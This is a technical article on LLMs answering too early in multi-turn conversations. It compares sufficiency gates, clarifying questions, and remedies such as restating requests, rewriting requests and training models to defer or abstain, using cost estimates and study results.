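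A classifier on hidden states takes even less computation to run. Kamiński and colleagues' gate uses hidden states that the assistant has to compute anyway, so a verdict requires almost no extra computation and no generated text. If the gate opens, the assistant can in principle continue from the same computation. If it doesn't, the system adds a short instruction to ask a question, and the assistant has to process only that extra text. Most of the work comes earlier, in collecting labeled conversations and training the classifier.

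The word-count classifier from the same study performed about as well and doesn't need a language model. It can run on an ordinary processor in a tiny fraction of a second, and it works with closed models whose hidden states the builder can't access. It also needs labeled conversations, but it takes so little computation that a builder should test it before using a large judge.

### When a gate saves tokens

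A gate can replace a long premature answer with a short deferral, which saves output tokens and leaves less text for both models to process later.

Suppose an ungated assistant would write a 150-token answer at each of five turns, and a gate replaces the first four with 30-token deferrals. That saves 480 output tokens per conversation, or $24 per 1,000 conversations with Astra. The shorter conversation also reduces the judge's input from 3,000 tokens to 1,800. Even without caching, a self-judge would then cost about $23 per 1,000 conversations, including its instructions, so the output savings would roughly cover its cost. The assistant would also read 1,200 fewer tokens.

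This case is favorable because the gate blocks every early answer and adds no turns. If the judge wrongly blocks the fifth answer as well, both models must read the whole conversation again at a sixth turn. When the judge wrongly allows an early answer, the gate saves no computation and still adds a judging call. The gate also saves little when answers are short, such as a one-line database query.

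Chen and colleagues don't report token counts for their gates, but the gates could plausibly save tokens. Their training method also taught models to replace long early attempts with brief deferrals, and it cut tokens by up to a third without changing the number of turns.

### What an unnecessary question costs

Each unnecessary deferral makes the user read and reply to another message. If that takes 20 seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the deferral costs about 11 cents. That would pay for using Luna to judge about 300 conversations, or Astra without a cache to judge three.

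A more expensive judge can therefore be worth using if it produces fewer false noes. Under these assumptions, Astra would be worth its extra price over Luna if it prevented one unnecessary question in about every three conversations without a cache, or one in about every 15 with the assistant's cache.

The classifier gate that Kamiński and colleagues tested lengthened conversations, so its main drawback in use would probably be the extra time it takes from users, though many of its questions were necessary.

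### How clarifying questions affect what users check

Questions also change how people treat the answer that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people recruited online. Each participant completed three everyday tasks, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half the participants received a recommendation immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

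Each task had three fixed requirements. One of the three recommendations met them all, and each of the other two broke one. For example, a participant buying a smart lock might say they wanted to install it themselves. A flawed recommendation would respect that choice but propose a lock that took two weeks to arrive, when the task required installation within one week. The researchers prepared all the text in advance, so the recommendations had the same structure and similar length in both groups.

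| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing each recommendation (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Participants who had answered questions also reported less need to double-check the recommendations, but not significantly more trust in the assistant. Overall, they accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group.

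The questions had some real benefit, since requests to change a recommendation because of personal preference fell from 19% to 11%, and most participants didn't find the questions a burden. But acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and faulty recommendations, so the questions didn't make people better at telling them apart. The review times also exclude the time spent answering the questions, so the experiment doesn't show that asking saved users time overall.

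Participants were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the plan they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of those faulty recommendations, compared with 43% when the error was in another part, and named the error in 23% of cases, compared with 37%. Overall, participants who were asked questions named the error less often than those who weren't (30% versus 38%), but this difference could be due to chance.

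The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being asked questions, because the recommendations that followed questions also matched the user's stated preferences, while those without questions used preferences chosen at random. Zheng and colleagues think that feeling understood and receiving a personalized answer both contributed. The participants also had nothing at stake, and might check a real purchase more carefully.

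A false yes from the gate may do more harm after several questions than at the start of a conversation, because the user then has reason to think that the assistant has covered everything and may be less likely to notice what it missed. A builder could reduce this risk by having the assistant list its remaining assumptions with the answer.

### When to ask during a long task

An AI agent may take dozens of actions between one user message and the next, so a builder also has to decide when in the task to check for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this with 84 incomplete tasks and four models. They let an agent begin without one piece of information, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally takes. The agent couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment measured its value separately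 from the agent's ability to notice that it was missing.

The next table covers two kinds of missing information, the goal (what the agent should produce) and the input (which data it should use). The first benchmark contains short tasks with software tools, and the second contains repairs to real software. Each score is the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Success (%) | Full instructions | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never supplied |
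|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool tasks, goal missing | 80 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool tasks, input missing | 57 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| Software repair, goal missing | 83 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| Software repair, input missing | 83 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal was very useful at the start but almost useless by the halfway point. The value of a missing input fell more gradually, perhaps because agents could work out some of it by exploring. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint does worse than none at all, but this does not hold in general, because in their software results even information supplied after 90% of the work raised success well above the level without it. Most rows cover only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence.

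The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask a simulated user for help with office tasks. All the tasks were missing information, but agents could still solve some without it.

| Model | Sessions in which it asked | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
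| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | Not given |

GPT-5.2 asked questions more than twice as often as Claude but succeeded less often. When either model asked, it was usually too late to benefit fully from learning the goal. Newer models may behave differently.

These results favor checking the goal before an agent starts work, as the pipelines for research agents do. Running a judge after every action would also be expensive. If each of 100 actions adds 200 tokens to the transcript and the judge rereads it every time, the judge reads about a million tokens in total. That costs $10 per task with Astra and no cache, or 10 cents with Luna. A few checks at chosen points would cost far less.

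### A related gate in voice assistants

Voice assistants use a gate to decide whether the user has finished speaking. Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice assistants, has an optional feature that makes the model begin every reply with one of three symbols. The first means that the user's turn is complete, and the program speaks the reply. The other two mean that the user was cut off or needs time to think, and the program stays silent.

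This gate detects whether the user has finished speaking, but doesn't check whether the request contains enough information to answer. "How long until Jay is ready?" is a complete utterance, so the assistant should respond, but it doesn't contain enough information to solve the snowball problem. A user may also have given every necessary fact and still be in the middle of a sentence. A voice assistant may therefore need both gates, with the sufficiency judge running only after the user has stopped speaking.

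The design still has useful features for a sufficiency gate. The symbol should be a single token, because the model has to produce it before any speech can begin. The program also limits the wait by prompting the model to say something like "Go ahead, I'm listening." By default, it does this if the user stays silent for five seconds after being cut off, or ten seconds after asking for time.

Pipecat can also prepare a reply before confirming that the user has finished, and speak it only if the model marks the turn as complete. This reduces the delay but wastes some work on replies that are discarded.

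If the model omits a symbol, Pipecat logs a warning and speaks the reply anyway. A sufficiency gate that handled unreadable verdicts the same way would sometimes let through a premature answer, but a formatting error could never leave the user without a reply.

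## Do other remedies work better than a gate?

Other remedies have mostly done better than gates on benchmark accuracy. Some change the conversation the model reads, for example by repeating the user's earlier messages. Others retrain the model, which has produced the largest gains but requires access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

### Repeating the user's words

In 2025, the team that built the sharded benchmark tested two ways of repeating the user's words. In RECAP, the conversation runs as usual, and then one final user message repeats everything the user has said. In SNOWBALL (unrelated to the snowball problem), every user message repeats all the earlier ones before adding something new. The table gives averages over code, database queries, tool calls and math.

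| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, with RECAP | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Sharded, with SNOWBALL | 61.8 | 65.3 |

RECAP recovered about half of the loss between the full and sharded settings (44% and 52%), and SNOWBALL recovered 31% and 18%. Part of RECAP's gain may come from the extra turn, which gives the assistant another attempt and lets it answer if it had ended on a question.

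RECAP's last message contains roughly what the model receives in the concatenated setting, yet both models scored 14 to 18 points lower with RECAP. The main difference is that RECAP keeps the model's earlier replies in the history, so those replies probably cause the remaining gap.

A real chatbot can't use RECAP as tested, because the researchers added its extra message only after the shards had run out, and a chatbot can't tell which message will be the last. SNOWBALL avoids this problem by repeating everything at every turn, but that makes the conversation history much longer. Singh and colleagues add that when a conversation moves between separate requests, SNOWBALL often makes the model answer the old ones again.

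Kamiński and colleagues compared a RECAP-style restating message with their probe gate. Restating did significantly better on two of four models, Qwen and Granite, by about 14 points each. On those two, it also beat the oracle gate by more than 11 points. But the restating method used the position of the last turn, which the probe gate did not have.

A system can also shorten the history. In Singh and colleagues' method, a second model condenses four exchanges at a time in the background. This mainly saves money, since it removed up to 72% of the history's tokens in ten-turn conversations, while accuracy in the main test did not differ significantly from accuracy with the full text. The system first uses the condensed version at the sixth turn, so the method would not affect a five-turn problem.

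*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's messages but labels each one "confirmed" or "uncertain" according to how relevant it seems to the task. Scores rose in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. The method adds its labels at the final turn, so it has the same practical problem as RECAP. It can also label messages wrongly. In one math problem about dance students, it labeled the user's question "uncertain".

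### Rewriting the request

Liu and colleagues argue that models get lost because they misread what the user wants, not because they can't do the task. They split the probability of a reply *R*, given the conversation *C*, into two parts for each intent *I* that the user might have:

- P(*R* | *C*) = sum over all *I* of P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

A model's performance in a conversation depends on its ability to infer the request and its ability to carry out a clear request. The second ability should not depend on how the request arrived. Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger model can't close the gap, because it would only become better at guessing what the average user wants.

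Their remedy gives the two jobs to separate models:

1. In advance, an LLM called the Refiner compares failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, using five examples per task. It writes a short list of rules for interpreting the user.
2. At each turn, a second LLM, the Mediator, reads the rules and the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice.
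3. The assistant answers that request.

One of the rules for math is to take numbers only from the user and to ignore the assistant's replies. In the snowball problem, the Mediator would still produce a request that looked complete after the fourth message, and the assistant would report three hours. After the fifth message, the Mediator would write a new request that included the melting, and the assistant would start again without seeing its old answer. The Mediator can therefore keep a premature answer from affecting the next one, but it doesn't prevent the premature answer.

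| Average accuracy on four tasks (%) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.9 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| Sharded | 53.6 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
| Sharded, with the Mediator | 73.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |

The Mediator recovered 55% to 62% of the loss. The gains were largest on tool calls, at 40 to 46 points, and smallest on math for two of the three models. On GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation raised the average only to 54.7, and Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that forgetting isn't the main problem.

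The results are stronger evidence for rewriting than for the theory. By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has supplied every detail, so missing information can't explain a wrong answer at turn 5 of the snowball problem, though it can at turn 4.

The formula also assumes that once the model has identified the right request, the rest of the conversation makes no difference, which rules out any harm from the model's own earlier replies. The Mediator removes those replies, so its success could come from identifying the request correctly or from avoiding that harm. The claim about larger models also looks doubtful now that GPT-5.6-Luna loses only three points on code.

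It is also unclear how well the rules would work for real people. The Refiner learned them from the same kind of simulated user that appeared in the test, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these users all behave similarly.

### Training a model to wait, then to answer

*Found in Conversation*, which reported the failures of the two gates, proposes training instead. The method has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations:

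1. GPT-4o splits grade-school math problems into shards, using problems that aren't in the test.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes a deferral for every turn before the last. About 45% are questions and 55% are statements, with varied wording so that the model doesn't just memorize a phrase.
3. For the last turn, the model being trained solves the concatenated version of the problem ten times. Its correct solutions become the example answers.
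4. The model trains on the finished conversations. Its original weights stay fixed, and only a small set of added weights changes.

After this stage, the model tends to defer too often. The second stage, *self-distillation*, uses the model's good performance on single messages to correct its performance in conversations:

1. The partly trained model, called the student, goes through a sharded conversation and writes its own reply at every turn before the last.
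2. The original model, called the teacher, receives the same shards in one list and writes an answer.
3. At each token of that answer, the program compares the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the list, with the student's, given the conversation.
4. Training adjusts the student's added weights to make the two sets of probabilities more alike.

If *p* is the teacher's set of probabilities and *q* is the student's, the program measures their difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and averages it over the answer:

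- JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p*, *m*) + ½ KL(*q*, *m*), where *m* = (*p* + *q*) / 2
- KL(*p*, *m*) = sum over all possible tokens of *p* × ln(*p* / *m*)

For example, suppose the answer to the snowball problem so far ends with "so the pile grows each hour by". The teacher gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and "20" a probability of 0.1. If the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.10. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.01. The student gets this feedback on every token, not just a single mark for the final answer.

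| Result on sharded math | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training (%) | 39.2 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Accuracy after training (%) | 60.4 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 82.4 |
| Share of the loss recovered (%) | 100 | 100 | 76 | 82 | 75 |
| No attempt after the last shard, after training (%) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
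| Change in tokens per conversation (%) | +0.2 | −16.7 | −32.5 | −32.2 | −25.9 |

The loss here is the gap between the original model's sharded and concatenated scores. Training raised accuracy by at least 19 points on every model, while the gates and the waiting prompts added at most 7. The trained models also answered more reliably at the end, and excessive deferral fell sharply.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec tested the stages separately on Llama-3.1-8B:

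| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then self-distillation with prewritten deferrals | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then self-distillation with the student's own replies | 71.7 |

Teaching the model to defer recovered only 41% of the loss. The rest came from training it to answer at the end of a conversation, and most of that gain required conversations containing the model's own replies. A gate resembles deferral training because it makes the assistant wait but doesn't teach it to use the information it receives in the meantime. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the shortfall after fine-tuning may have come from the model deferring too often.

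After the training, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on concatenated problems fell from 60.2% to 52.6%, although the other models changed little. Extending the method to database queries and tool calls took another short round of training, with 45 to 201 examples. Phi-4's score then rose from 38.5% to 82.2% on sharded database queries and from 29.9% to 89.0% on sharded tool calls. The tool-call score is higher than its original single-message score, partly because the extra examples taught it the required format.

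The simulated user in these tests was cooperative. In a small check with 20 problems where the user first gave false values and later corrected them, the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without false values.

### Rewarding accuracy and abstention

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results instead of giving it examples to copy. A model rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing by abstaining when information is missing. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a reward for abstaining, in a method called RLAAR. The paper appeared at ACL 2026, a major conference on language processing.

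In most of RLAAR's training conversations, the simulated user reveals every shard, and the model earns 1 point if its last reply is correct. In about a tenth of them, the program withholds some shards, and the model earns 1 point if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Every other result earns nothing.

The conversations get longer as the model improves. Training starts with complete problems in a single message, and the program records the average reward. Training then moves to problems split into two shards, and adds another shard each time the average reward reaches 80% of that starting level, up to five. After that, the number of shards varies at random.

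RLAAR's two main results are for Qwen3-8B and measure different things:

- The first rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. It is sharded accuracy divided by concatenated accuracy, averaged over math, code, database queries and tool calls. It shows how much of its single-message ability the model keeps in a conversation, not how often it is right. Average sharded accuracy rose from 50.6% to 60.6%.
- The second rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. It is the share of conversations with withheld shards in which the model indicated that it couldn't solve the problem yet, according to GPT-4o. The trained model still failed to do so in about a quarter of these conversations.

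The mix of rewards matters a great deal. The next table shows how a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed as the share of training conversations with withheld shards increased.

| Training conversations with withheld shards | Sharded ÷ concatenated accuracy (%) | Correct abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

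The model became more accurate but abstained less when it got no reward for abstaining, and too large a reward taught it to abstain even when it had enough information. A builder who tunes a gate's threshold faces a similar tradeoff, but can change the threshold without retraining the model.

RLAAR and *Found in Conversation* both trained Qwen2.5-7B, with almost identical results on sharded math. RLAAR raised the model's accuracy from 59.8% to 79.2%, and *Found in Conversation* raised it from 58.9% to 78.7%. These were separate experiments, so the small difference means little. *Found in Conversation* also teaches the model to ask for specific details, whereas RLAAR rewards only a refusal.

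Waiting may not be necessary for high accuracy. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to recover from their earlier replies instead of abstaining. The model earns a reward for a correct last reply, plus a smaller one if the original model would likely have written that reply after seeing all the information in one message.

On Qwen2.5-7B, this method kept 74.4% of single-message accuracy over the same four tasks, compared with 76.4% for RLAAR and 54.6% without training. It did better than RLAAR on math and tool calls, and worse on code and database queries. It used only math problems in training, whereas RLAAR also used code.

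Chen, Zhang and colleagues also point out a case where abstaining doesn't help. A user may make a complete request that contains a mistake, notice the mistake after seeing the answer, and correct it. A judge would let the assistant answer the original request because nothing is visibly missing. The assistant then has to be able to abandon its first answer. On math problems of this kind, the training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 66.9% to 82.2%.

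### When a gate still has a case

If a model can recover from an early answer, a gate mainly protects users who act on that answer. The remedies differ in whether they protect these users and whether they work with a closed model.

| Remedy | Works with a closed model | Can hold back an early answer |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP, SNOWBALL | Yes | No |
| Mediator | Yes | No |
| *Found in Conversation*, RLAAR | No | Yes |
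| Training to recover from earlier replies | No | No |
| Gate with a prompted judge | Yes | Yes |

A builder who uses a closed model and cares only about the final answer should try restating or rewriting first. A gate is worth adding when the first answer can do harm that a later correction won't undo. For example, a user may take the wrong dose of a medicine, or an agent may send a payment or delete a file. If the user wants a rough draft of an essay or a program, an early attempt does little harm and may help the user work out what to ask for.

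A gate can also make the decision easier to audit. The operator can record each verdict with the conversation the judge read, measure both kinds of error, and adjust the judge without changing the assistant. The record helps a hospital or bank that has to explain why its system answered when it did, although a recorded verdict can still be wrong. A trained model decides as part of writing its reply, so there may be no separate verdict to inspect.

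The gate also has to be reliable enough for the job. Kamiński and colleagues advise against using their gates as a safeguard because the gates didn't work better than simple prompts. For a payment or a deletion, checking a fixed list of required details and asking the user for a final confirmation would probably be safer than relying on a judge's general impression.

None of these methods excludes a gate, and some could work well with one. A yes from the judge could trigger a RECAP-style message, so the system would no longer need to know which turn is last. If the yes came too early, the system could restate everything again at the next turn. The judge could also check the Mediator's rewritten request, which is shorter than the conversation and leaves out the assistant's guesses.

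Adding a gate to a model that already waits is riskier. The trained Phi-4 fails to attempt an answer after the last shard in only 1.9% of conversations, so it rarely waits too long. If a judge wrongly blocked the answer in 10% of complete conversations, and each ended there, accuracy could fall from 82.4% to about 74%. The gate would be worth adding only if it stopped enough harmful early answers to make up for the good ones it blocked.
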